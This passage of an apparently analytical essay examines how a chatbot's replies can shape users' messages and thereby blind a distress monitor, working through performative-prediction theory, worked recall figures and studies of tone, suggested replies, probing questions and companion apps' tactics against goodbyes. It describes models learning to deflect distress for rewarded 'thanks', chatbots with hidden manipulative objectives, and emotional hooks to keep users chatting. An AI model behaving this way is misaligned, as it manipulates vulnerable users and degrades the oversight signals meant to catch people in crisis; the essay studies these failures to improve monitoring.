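One could judge these episodes by four tests: whether the user's state improved, whether she would endorse the influence if she knew about it, whether she remains free and able to report trouble, and whether the model would behave the same way if no one were measuring. The table gives likely answers for the first three. The answer to the fourth depends on how the model acquired the behaviour.

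| Episode | State improved? | Endorsed if told? | Free and able to report trouble? |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalation | Less fear, though the job is still gone | Probably | Yes, if the model leaves the subject open |
| Cheerful deflection | Perhaps for an evening | Only if she wanted a distraction | Free, but the conversation has ended |
| Discouraging complaint | No | Unlikely | Less free, because complaining now carries guilt |
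| Lasting change in expectations | Disputed | Depends on when one asks | Free, but she may see nothing to report |

The test closest to Roger and colleagues' definition is whether the user's state improved. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach in a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. This definition does not depend on the model's motives, and it does not treat changed behaviour or deference to the model as bad in itself. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows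 what a person went on to believe or do, and a distress monitor has the same limitation.

Judging whether a user has improved also requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues explain that comparing people with their earlier selves wrongly attributes every change to the system, since people change anyway. A panic may pass by morning without any chatbot. One could instead estimate what would have happened without the system, but would have to decide whether "without" means no chatbot, a different chatbot or a friend on the phone. The woman with lowered expectations is a harder case. She may be more content because she wants less, and whether that is an improvement is a question about values.

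Feeling better is not enough, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists, as one tactic of manipulation, inducing an emotional state that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. If the woman were rightly afraid of a violent partner, a soothing conversation that made staying at home seem reasonable could lower her distress and raise her risk. De-escalation passes this test when it leaves her better able to deal with the danger, which a measure of mood would not show.

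The endorsement test concerns the means of influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows but does not assent has been coerced. A chatbot that de-escalates well can usually say what it is doing and still have the user's assent, as in "Let's slow down, because it's hard to plan in a panic." Cheerful deflection passes the test only if the user wants a distraction. She would probably not assent if the chatbot said, "I'm changing the subject so that you'll stop talking about this."

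There is some evidence that disclosure weakens hidden influence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Those who used an interface that pointed out its manipulative tactics and hidden incentives shifted their beliefs 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. Being told that they were facing manipulation may itself have made people wary, so the result does not show how users would react to a neutral description of comforting behaviour.

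User ratings are not a substitute for informed endorsement. In Sharma and colleagues' data, conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Influence can also be open and still be illegitimate. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) use guilt trips to show that defining manipulation as covert influence leaves some cases out. The woman who apologised for complaining may have known that the chatbot was making her feel guilty.

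If a chatbot's influence has changed what a user wants, her later approval may result from that influence. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement so well designed that, five years later, a viewer decides to devote his life to making paperclips and endorses the result. They suggest looking at other futures that seemed equally good to him beforehand, and being suspicious if only the one with the advertisement leads to paperclips. They also suggest that the people who evaluate a future should not be the people living in it, so that making those people easier to please cannot raise the score. User-based signals don't meet this condition, because the person being influenced also supplies the evaluation. A developer could partly address this by asking users at the start what they want from the chatbot, and comparing their later expectations with those of people who used a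 different version.

It is easier to judge whether she is still free and able to report trouble, because that doesn't require knowing how she feels. This also matters most to a monitor, which can recover from one misleading message if she can still send an accurate one the next day. Discouraging complaints fails this test directly. De-escalation passes if the model leaves room to return to the subject, for example by asking again about her safety before the conversation ends. But to be able to report trouble, she also has to recognise that something is wrong and believe that saying so is worthwhile, and lasting changes in her expectations damage that ability. The test would also pass a model that kept pressing a terrified person for details, because she would still be entirely free to report trouble, even though the questioning might make her terror worse.

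Whether the model would behave the same if no one measured distress is a question about the cause of the behaviour, not about the user. Switching off the monitor would not answer it, because a habit learned when training rewarded calm replies from users will persist without the monitor. The useful comparison is with a model that had the same training except for that reward. Any of the four episodes could pass or fail this test. A model may have picked up cheerful goodbyes from ordinary human writing, and would then deflect the woman's distress even if distress had never been measured. Another may have learned excellent de-escalation because developers rewarded falling distress, and would do it less without the reward. The test can therefore identify why a behaviour arose, but not whether it is good care.

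### Must the model intend it?

The stricter definition of tampering requires something like intention, and so do many accounts of manipulation. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, discusses an account by the philosopher Robert Noggle in which a manipulator intentionally influences someone's attitudes. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. They hold that manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails or turns out well.

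The main argument for requiring intent is that it excludes accidents. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that tries out actions during training and once happens to do something covert and harmful that its reward would favour. Calling this manipulation seems too harsh if the system does not do it consistently. Similarly, almost any courtesy in conversation affects what people say next, so a definition without intent or some other limit could count every "good night" as tampering. Intent also helps predict what happens after a fix, because a system that plans to obtain calmer messages may find another way to get them when a developer blocks the first.

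Carroll and colleagues suggest that a machine has intent when its behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. One of them, Henry Ashton, has proposed more definite conditions: the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. A model that cheerfully deflects easily meets the first two, because it could have asked a question instead and it can read the user's next message. Whether it benefits depends on its training objective, and researchers cannot yet reliably read the internal processes that determine whether it foresees the "thanks".

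That difficulty is the best practical argument against requiring intent. There is no agreed way to measure intent in an AI system, so a rule that depended on it would often be impossible to apply. Standards for humans vary too. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional under American law but not under British law, and they cite a philosophical account on which pursuing an aim while being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes imputing intent to an AI from its designers, the purpose of the product, its user or the foreseeable effects of its behaviour. A company would then be responsible if it rewarded a chatbot for cheerful replies from users and could have foreseen that the chatbot would learn to avoid painful subjects, whether or not the chatbot planned anything.

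A model's effect on users still has to be measured separately from its tactics. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Searching a model's replies for manipulative tactics could therefore miss the replies that affect users most.

Intent makes no difference to a monitor's accuracy. If the woman writes "thanks" and goes to bed in despair, the monitor's reading is wrong whether the model planned it or was only following polite convention. It is reasonable to call this tampering in the broad sense and to report any evidence of intent separately, because intent and incentives matter when a developer decides what to fix. Better examples of supportive conversation might be enough to fix cheerful deflection that comes from habits in human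 writing. But if the deflection grew because calmer messages earned a reward, that reward would work against the new examples for as long as it stayed in place.

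## What happens to a monitor's accuracy when the model shapes its inputs?

A monitor can recognise distressed messages as well as before and still find fewer of the people in distress. As a hypothetical example, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 1,500 of them are in distress, which is about the rate at which OpenAI found explicit suicidal indicators among ChatGPT's weekly users. Of those 1,500, 80% mention their distress in their messages. The monitor flags 90% of the users who mention it, none of the distressed users who don't, and 0.1% of the users who are not in distress. It therefore flags 1,080 people correctly and about 999 by mistake, or about 2,079 in total.

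The company then releases a new conversational model that ends discussion of painful subjects sooner, and the share of distressed users who say they are distressed falls to 50%. The monitor and the number of distressed users are unchanged, but the monitor now flags only 675 of those users, so its recall over all distressed users drops from 72% to 45%.

The company's usual checks could miss this. Recall is still 90% on messages that readers have labelled as distressed, because readers can label only the distress that users express. Flags fall from 2,079 to 1,674, but the company might conclude that fewer people are in distress. The monitor would also have flagged about 1,674 users if the number of people in distress had really fallen from 1,500 to about 938 and 80% of them still said so.

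| | Before the release | Fewer distressed users say so | Fewer users are in distress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in distress | 1,500 | 1,500 | 938 |
| Distressed users who say so | 1,200 | 750 | 750 |
| Correct flags | 1,080 | 675 | 675 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 999 |
| Total flags | 2,079 | 1,674 | 1,674 |
| Recall on labelled text | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Recall over all distressed users | 72% | 45% | 72% |
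| Distressed users missed | 420 | 825 | 263 |

Reviewing every flag by hand would not show which explanation is right, because reviewers would find about 675 real cases among the 1,674 flags either way. The total depends on the number of distressed users multiplied by the share who say so, which is 750 under both explanations. Distress could have risen by a quarter, to 1,875 users, and left the total almost unchanged if only 40% of them said so. To distinguish these possibilities, the company would need an experiment or information from outside the messages.

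Even a classifier that caught every user who expressed distress would find only 750 of the 1,500, or 50%, which is well short of the 72% that the imperfect monitor found before the release. The company could lower the threshold for a flag, but that helps only if the quiet users write at least slightly differently from everyone else. If they don't, the monitor would have to flag about half of all users to catch half of the quiet ones.

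In research on data streams, concept drift is a change in the process that generates the data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds, including a change in how common a condition is, written P(Y), and a change in what its cases look like, written P(X|Y). Here Y is whether a user is in distress and X is what the user writes. A real fall in distress changes P(Y), and the new conversational model changed P(X|Y). The paper points out that ordinary drift detectors don't show whether a deployed model caused the drift.

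### Predictions that change their own data

The usual remedy for an outdated classifier is to retrain it on recent data. Performative prediction is the theory of what happens when that data partly results from the system being retrained. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank that predicts an applicant will default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Predictions can also make themselves wrong. If a navigation app sends enough drivers down the fastest road, that road stops being the fastest. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the driving example to distinguish the theory from Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, because the drivers change the data without trying to manipulate anything.

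In the notation of the theory, θ stands for a monitor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A data point z consists of features, here a user's messages, and an outcome, here whether the user is in distress. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the monitor is about z. The distribution map D says which data the population produces once a given monitor is in use, so D(θ) is the distribution of data under the monitor θ. Performative risk is the monitor's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

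PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

Ordinary machine learning treats the data distribution as fixed, so changing the model's parameters θ affects only the loss. Here the distribution also depends on θ, the monitor's parameters, so changing the monitor also changes the data used to evaluate it.

A monitor can be good in two senses. A performatively optimal monitor has the lowest performative risk of any monitor. A performatively stable monitor is the best one for the data that results from deploying it, although another monitor might do better on the data that would result from deploying that one instead. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, in general, neither property implies the other.

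Repeated retraining means deploying a monitor, collecting the resulting data, fitting the best monitor to that data, and deploying the new monitor. If the process reaches a stable monitor, it stops there, because retraining returns the same parameters.

### When retraining settles down

The central theorem in Perdomo and colleagues gives conditions under which repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable point. It uses three quantities:

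- ε is the sensitivity of the population. If the parameters of two monitors are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The difference between two sets of data is their earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. If a data point or the parameters change by some amount, the slope of the loss changes by at most β times that amount.
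- γ is the strong convexity of the loss. Plotted against the parameters, the loss curves upwards like a bowl, and γ is the least that it curves. A strongly curved bowl has a single, clearly defined lowest point.

Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable monitor from any starting point if ε is smaller than γ/β. Changing the monitor by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, and changing the data by one unit shifts the best-fitting monitor by at most β/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance to the stable monitor by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1 under this condition. If that factor is one half, ten rounds bring the monitor at least 1,024 times closer to the stable one.

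If any one of these conditions fails, retraining can fail to converge. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. With retraining, the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable prediction exists. Something similar might happen with a monitor if users fell silent when alerts became common and opened up again when alerts became rare.

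Such abrupt reactions are plausible wherever a system acts on a threshold, as a crisis banner does. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite schools in Wisconsin that offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. The actual graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, which violates the theorem's condition that similar predictions lead to similar data.

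Farina and Perdomo prove that a form of stability is achievable even then, whatever the distribution map. Their result concerns online learning, in which a system updates its parameters as each new data point arrives. Regret is the total loss of the successive models minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight. An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for common methods such as gradient descent when the loss is convex. Suppose a developer runs such an algorithm for T rounds, keeps all T models, and picks one at random for each new user. On the data that this mixture produces, no single fixed model's average loss would be lower than the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T.

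The guarantee applies to the random mixture, and there may be no single model with the same property. In the alternating example, retraining on all past outcomes, instead of only the latest ones, brings the predictions ever closer to one half, the optimal prediction in that example. The proof also covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models. This matters for a chatbot because someone who has spent months learning that it offers only sympathy won't immediately write differently when a new version comes out.

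### Two systems and one group of users

In the basic theory, the data depend only on the predictor, but a monitor's data depend mostly on another system, the conversational model. If φ denotes that model's parameters, the distribution of messages becomes D(φ, θ). In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) study this kind of situation, in which several systems each receive data that depend on all of them. Their examples include navigation apps that share the same roads. The conversational model and the monitor form a feedback loop only if the monitor's readings affect the model.

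If they don't, the company may release new versions of the chatbot for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Each release changes what users write, but for the monitor this is ordinary distribution shift, like the arrival of new slang. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports that safety classifiers commonly get worse as users' messages change. Its method uses a classifier's internal activity to estimate which decisions are wrong by the operator's standards, and corrects some of them. In tests on three classifiers, it caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that the classifier had missed. The same estimates can warn of a shift without new labels. This might help if users began to express distress in unfamiliar words, but not with a desperate user whose conversation reads just like a contented user's.

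Even a monitor that has no influence on the model's training affects its own data a little, since a user who sees a crisis banner may write differently afterwards. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two sources of change in one formula:

D_t = (1 − α_t) D(θ_t) + α_t P_t

Here D_t is the distribution of the data at time t, D(θ_t) is the part that responds to the deployed predictor, and P_t is the part that changes for other reasons. The weight α_t runs from 0, where all the change comes from the predictor, to 1, where none of it does. For a monitor that only shows banners, α_t is probably close to 1, and a new release of the chatbot changes P_t.

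A feedback loop forms when the company trains the conversational model on the monitor's readings or uses them to decide which version to release. The readings influence the model, the model influences what users write, and those messages produce the next readings. In the worked example, a company that preferred the version with fewer flags would choose the one that leaves 825 distressed users unnoticed over the one that leaves 420, even if nobody had trained that version to reduce flags. If the company also retrains the monitor on the new messages, both systems adapt to data that the other helped create.

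Training the conversational model on the monitor's output also makes the convergence theorem harder to apply. A small change to the monitor would otherwise affect users only through banners and alerts, but now it also changes which replies score well, and training may find quite different replies as a result. The sensitivity ε could then be much larger, perhaps too large to satisfy the theorem's condition. Farina and Perdomo's result extends to several systems if each one runs a no-regret algorithm on its own losses, but stability then means only that no system could lower its own loss by changing alone. If the conversational model's loss counts flags, both systems can be stable while the monitor misses people in distress.

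*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own inputs. In its example, a company judges a recommendation system by how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The system can score better by learning what users like, as intended, or by changing users so that their clicks are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, separate these effects by splitting performative risk into a new model's loss on the current data and the change in its loss that occurs because deploying it changes the data. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second steering. With a distress monitor, most of the steering would come from the conversational model, and the result could make both systems look better than they are,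 since messages that never mention distress are easy to classify.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar closed loop without a monitor. In each round, a model generates several outputs, a user picks one, and the developer trains the next model on the users' picks. Users tend to pick what matches their current preferences, and those preferences drift towards whatever the model now produces. When the picks are the only training data, the model can end up producing only one output, with users' preferences shifted to match. This can happen with any output that the model already produces often enough and users already lean towards. If the developer mixes in a large enough share of outside reference data each round, the system instead settles into the same equilibrium wherever it starts.

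Wei and colleagues tested these results on small generators of images and text, so the results don't measure how quickly real users change. They do suggest how quick reassurance could come to dominate a chatbot's replies. Users who had grown used to reassurance would thank the model for it, and training on those thanks would make the model reassure them more, even if reassurance had only a modest lead over more probing replies at first.

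### Why stability is no comfort

A company can test for stability by retraining the monitor on current data and checking whether the new version does better. If it doesn't, the company may conclude that the monitor is working. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to an echo chamber, because the data at a stable point never contradict the model that helped produce them.

In the extreme case, the chatbot's replies lead all 1,500 distressed users to write exactly what contented users write. Readers label every message as fine and the monitor flags nobody, so it misses every distressed user but makes no mistakes by the readers' labels. The monitor is optimal on those labels, and it is stable because retraining would produce the same monitor.

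Even if the company somehow learned which users were in distress, no monitor reading these messages could do better than give every user the same probability, 0.15%, which is no basis for choosing whom to flag. The messages would become informative again only with a different conversational model, one that encouraged users to open up. Retraining the monitor uses the existing messages and leaves the conversational model unchanged.

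Retraining can settle on a bad model even when the data remain informative. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the only stable model can be the worst one. A numerical version of their example has a single parameter θ between −1 and 1. Every data point z equals 0.75 times the deployed θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz, where lower is better. Starting from θ = 1, retraining moves to 0.75, then to about 0.56, and on towards 0, the stable point. The loss after each deployment rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 and finally to 0, the highest value that any θ can give. Each round of retraining lowers the loss on the latest data, but the data then shift, which raises the loss by more than retraining lowered it. The example meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem, so retraining reliably leads to the worst model.

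Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the data change. A stable monitor is therefore nearly optimal if the population reacts weakly (ε is small) and the loss is well behaved. Miller and colleagues argue that L is often so large that the bound is useless, as it is in their example. The bound also compares monitors by their loss on whatever labels the company has.

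### What the labels leave out

The theorems assume that the learner eventually sees the true outcome, as a bank does when a borrower repays or defaults. The mathematics also works with readers' labels in place of true outcomes, but retraining can then converge to a monitor that misses more than half of the people in distress, as the one in the worked example does.

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study decisions that determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank, for instance, learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. In their simplest example, every case is positive, but the model gets labels only for the 10% of cases that share a certain feature. With all the labels, the best setting for its one parameter is 0. Retraining on the visible labels pushes the parameter to the highest value allowed, however high that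 is. The population does not react to the model in this example, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels.

A company would have the same problem if it retrained its monitor on human reviewers' verdicts on flagged conversations. In the worked example, the new training data would include none of the 825 people the monitor missed.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a partial remedy. The developer sets lower and upper limits on the probability that an unlabelled case is positive, then trains the model against the worst case within those limits. The trained model stays within a bounded distance of the stable model that full labels would have produced, and it gets closer as the limits narrow. A developer might derive these limits from clinical interviews with a random sample of users. Without outside information, the limits are 0 and 1, and the guarantee is weakest.

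A sample can also mislead because the people in it react differently from everyone else. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) considers predictions that affect both an app's existing users and the wider population. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the predictions look most accurate in the data the developer can see. This could happen with a monitor if the users who agreed to take part in checks were also the most willing to talk about their distress.

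Retraining may help when good labels are available. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies what happens when developers repeatedly retrain both a language model and the reward model that scores it, using new human feedback each time. Over successive rounds, the language model tended to exploit the reward model's quirks less, because the reward model came closer to the true preferences. That improvement depends on accurate feedback. If a chatbot has led users to hide their distress, training a monitor on more of their messages will not help it judge how they feel.

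Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, makes the condition precise. He supposes that the average outcome for a case is *as* + *bh*, where *s* is a stable signal that no model influences, *h* is the deployed model's prediction, and *a* and *b* are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. A video's watch time, for instance, depends partly on its quality and partly on how prominently a platform displays it after predicting that people will watch. If the developer adds a penalty *d* for large predictions, each round of retraining produces a new prediction:

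new prediction = (*as* + *b* × old prediction) / (1 + *d*)

Whenever |*b*| < 1 + *d*, the predictions converge to *as*/(1 + *d* − *b*), a multiple of the stable signal *s*. For example, with a weak signal (*a* = 0.2), strong feedback (*b* = 3) and a penalty of *d* = 6, the predictions settle at 0.05*s*. They are too small but rank the cases correctly, even though the feedback is fifteen times as strong as the signal.

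Hardt's result requires *a* to be greater than zero. If *a* is zero, the same formula shrinks the predictions towards zero, and the monitor eventually treats everyone alike. Labels that readers assign to messages do contain a signal, but it reflects how much distress users express. Retraining can recover how much distress they feel only if some labels come from a source that the chatbot's replies do not influence.

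## How far can a chatbot change what users write, believe and want?

In the worked example, the monitor's recall fell because a new chatbot made distressed users less likely to mention their distress. The size of that change was invented, and no known experiment has measured how large it could be. Researchers have measured related effects, such as changes in the tone of users' messages, how much personal information they reveal, and how long they keep writing after saying goodbye.

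The evidence is strongest for the simplest kinds of influence. People give more information when a chatbot asks for it and send more messages when it gives them a reason to stay. There is weaker evidence that a chatbot's tone changes the tone people use in their own words. Chatbots can also change what people believe, but no one has tested whether such changes affect what people later write unprompted.

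### Tone within a conversation

In Heffner and colleagues' happiness experiment, each chatbot user had three conversations, with fewer than four exchanges on average. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the sentiment of every message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and the chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases.

The researchers then predicted the sentiment of each user message from the previous message on each side. Leaving out the constant and the error, their model was:

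user's sentiment now = 0.21 × user's previous sentiment + 0.35 × chatbot's previous sentiment

The chatbot's last message therefore predicted the user's next one better than the user's own last message did, mainly because of the negative topics.

Part of this pattern could arise without any influence from the chatbot. Users' messages became more positive during conversations on negative topics and slightly less positive on positive topics, although the chatbot's tone on positive topics barely changed. Someone who begins with the worst moment of a bad week will probably move on to more ordinary details no matter who is listening. The journal writers wrote only one entry per topic, so their entries cannot show how tone changes when nobody replies. If users become more positive for their own reasons while the chatbot also becomes more positive, the model will link the two changes.

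The comparison of happiness ratings is more convincing. The chatbot users' opening messages, written before the chatbot had replied, were similar to the journal entries in length and sentiment, which suggests that the later gap in happiness came from the conversation. The chatbot users were older on average (45 against 37) and a smaller share were women (43% against 62%), but the result held when Heffner and colleagues controlled for age, gender, education and depression.

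Another problem with conversation logs is that chatbots copy their users. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots that users had posted as screenshots on Reddit. An automated classifier scored each message for eight emotions. For all eight, the more of the emotion a user's message contained, the more of it the chatbot's reply tended to contain, and the link was strongest for joy. They also checked which side was first to express each emotion strongly, and users led in seven of the eight.

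If a user is sad throughout a conversation and the chatbot mirrors every message, each sad reply will come just before another sad message, even though the replies have changed nothing. Heffner and colleagues' model adjusted for the user's last message, but one short message is a rough measure of mood, and whatever it misses can look like influence from the chatbot. The Reddit logs cannot rule out real influence either, since users chose what to post, often because it was sensational, and the excerpts averaged only five or six turns.

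Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by assigning the chatbot's tone at random. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 people eight minutes to find an embassy on a city map with a chatbot's help. About half got a warm, encouraging chatbot and the rest got a brief, businesslike one, and both gave the same directions. The friendly chatbot wrote longer messages with more positive words, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups of users in how many messages they sent or how long the messages were. They also found no movement towards the chatbot's style and no clear increase in users' positive words.

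Users' wording did correlate with the chatbot's in 15 of 37 categories, including numbers, pronouns and, weakly, positive emotion words (a correlation of 0.14). But the chatbot could see what users wrote, so it may have been copying them. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, and people looking for an embassy have little reason to express feelings.

In *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?*, Chiang, Laban and Gunes (2025) report a different result from an experiment on more personal conversations. People who talked with an empathetic chatbot wrote longer and more positive messages than those who talked with a neutral one. Together with Heffner and colleagues' results on negative topics, this suggests that a chatbot's tone matters more in conversations about feelings, the kind a distress monitor has to assess. However, users of the empathetic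 chatbot also reported a greater improvement in mood, so a monitor that rated their messages as happier would have been at least partly right. To show that a chatbot can mislead a monitor by steering users, an experiment would need to find messages that became more positive when the writer's mood did not.

A warm reply can also have the opposite effect. In *Is AI mingling or bullying me?*, some cheerful Weibo users turned angry after supportive replies, and some after dismissive ones.

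### Suggested replies

When a system suggests replies, it writes the words and the user only has to approve them. The system's designers partly decide which kinds of replies it offers. Without their intervention, such systems tend to suggest agreeable ones. *Smart Reply* (2016), a paper on Google's email feature, reports that the model gave low scores to negative answers such as "I can't make it". To give users a real choice, the engineers added a rule that put a negative reply in third place if the best suggestions included a positive one and none of the top three was negative.

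*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* reports two experiments on how such suggestions affect conversations between people. In one, 291 pairs discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. Each pair saw positive suggestions, negative suggestions, Google's suggestions or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than conversations with positive suggestions, by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how much conversations normally vary). Google's suggestions made no significant difference compared with none.

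When the researchers removed the suggested messages and analysed only what people had written themselves, the differences between the four groups nearly disappeared. The suggestions had changed the conversations because people sent them, and there was no sign that seeing a suggestion changed how people wrote on their own. This conflicts with the account in *Human 2.0?*, which says the effect remained.

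In the other experiment, with 219 pairs of people, the app decided at random whether to offer each person Google's suggestions. People who had suggestions sent slightly more positive messages, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers excluded the suggested messages. However, people whose partner relied more on suggestions wrote more positively even in messages they composed themselves.

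That is fairly direct evidence that cheerful machine-written text can prompt cheerful replies, because suggestions were assigned at random and the recipients did not know which messages were machine-written. It isn't conclusive, because the result only just reached statistical significance and the recipients knew that they were talking with a person. A strong effect should also have appeared in the experiment with 291 pairs, where both partners could send positive suggestions, but the messages people wrote themselves were no more positive there.

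Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, asked 346 employees of two German companies to answer twelve work emails, each with three suggested replies that they could accept or ignore. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1 in this table.

| Suggestions | Average sentiment of suggestions | Average sentiment of replies | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by employees | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92.1% |
| Generated by AI | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87.4% |
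| Generated by AI, with a few seconds to answer | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83.0% |

More positive suggestions led to more positive replies, but most of those replies were the suggestions themselves. Wenker attributes the difference to priming, in which seeing a suggestion makes a similar answer come to mind. His results do not separate priming from people simply accepting the suggestions. Under time pressure, people accepted fewer suggestions and still replied more positively. Priming could explain this, or people in a hurry may choose the most agreeable answer.

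How a suggestion works makes little difference to a monitor if tapped replies appear in the transcript as ordinary user messages. Suggested replies affect a user-based signal more directly than any other influence described here, and a company can measure this influence just by recording which messages began as suggestions.

### Asking for more

A chatbot can also change what users reveal by asking about it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to one of twelve chatbots and let them talk about anything they liked. Three of the chatbots were ordinary. The other nine tried to collect personal information in one of three ways:

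- The direct chatbots simply asked for it.
- The user-benefit chatbots answered the user's request first and then asked.
- The reciprocal chatbots also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, and promised not to judge.

A program then counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. People told the ordinary chatbots almost nothing about themselves, and told all three kinds of information-seeking chatbot significantly more. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected significantly more than the reciprocal ones, whose approach the paper's summary emphasises, though all three kinds asked for it about equally often.

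The count includes information that people made up. Zhan and colleagues checked some of the answers against the participants' recruitment profiles and confirmed that 40 people had given false details. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot, four to a reciprocal one and three to an ordinary one. The direct and user-benefit chatbots got more answers, but a larger share of those answers was probably false. People found the reciprocal chatbots as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, and their questions equally relevant.

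The researchers also offered people a more personal experience if they filled in a form before chatting. Only 24% of those who saw the form disclosed anything, against more than 90% of those who talked to a chatbot that sought personal information, so questions are evidently harder to skip in a conversation than on a form.

These results do not apply directly to distress, because people mostly disclosed their age, hobbies and country, and revealed health problems and income less often. Still, asking made such a large difference that it seems likely to have a similar effect on how often people disclose distress. A developer could reduce these disclosures without meaning to conceal anything. If a new version of a chatbot asked fewer personal questions, perhaps to protect privacy, its users would probably mention fewer troubles, and a monitor would flag fewer of them.

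People also seem to share more with chatbots they find empathetic. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants reported doing this, and one described telling a chatbot at length about grieving for a father. But sympathy that seemed to replace practical help made some participants suspicious, and one felt manipulated when a chatbot acknowledged their frustration but skipped over its cause. These are self-reports, so they may not match what participants typed.

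In *A Robot That Listens* (2025), participants talked with a robot that either gave no special signs of listening, gave brief signals of attention, or combined those signals with active listening. They spoke significantly more often to the robot that did both than to the one that did neither, and tended to disclose more about their feelings. Yet they did not rate it as significantly more empathetic or feel closer to it. In speech, at least, a listener's behaviour can change how much people say without changing what they think of the listener.

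The way people communicate with a chatbot can also affect how much they disclose. In the randomised trial *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), people disclosed more about themselves when typing than when speaking, possibly because other people can overhear speech. Those who spoke disclosed more overall to an engaging voice than to a neutral one. A company that moved its users from text to voice might therefore see them express less distress even if its model behaved the same.

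### When users try to leave

A chatbot can prolong a conversation as well as shorten it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular companion apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, between 13.5% and 59% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, while the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used one.

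The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, then had to pick one of three ready-made farewells. The companion answered with a friendly goodbye or with one of five messages modelled on those from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting.

For each tactic, two of the researchers read 50 conversations in which the participant had written something more. The table's last three columns describe those conversations, and one conversation can count in more than one column. The averages cover everyone, including people who left at once.

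| Companion's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further words | Polite | Curious | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 0.23 | 2.5 | Not coded | Not coded | Not coded |
| Hints at something left to say | 3.60 | 17.4 | 22.4% | 100% | 4.1% |
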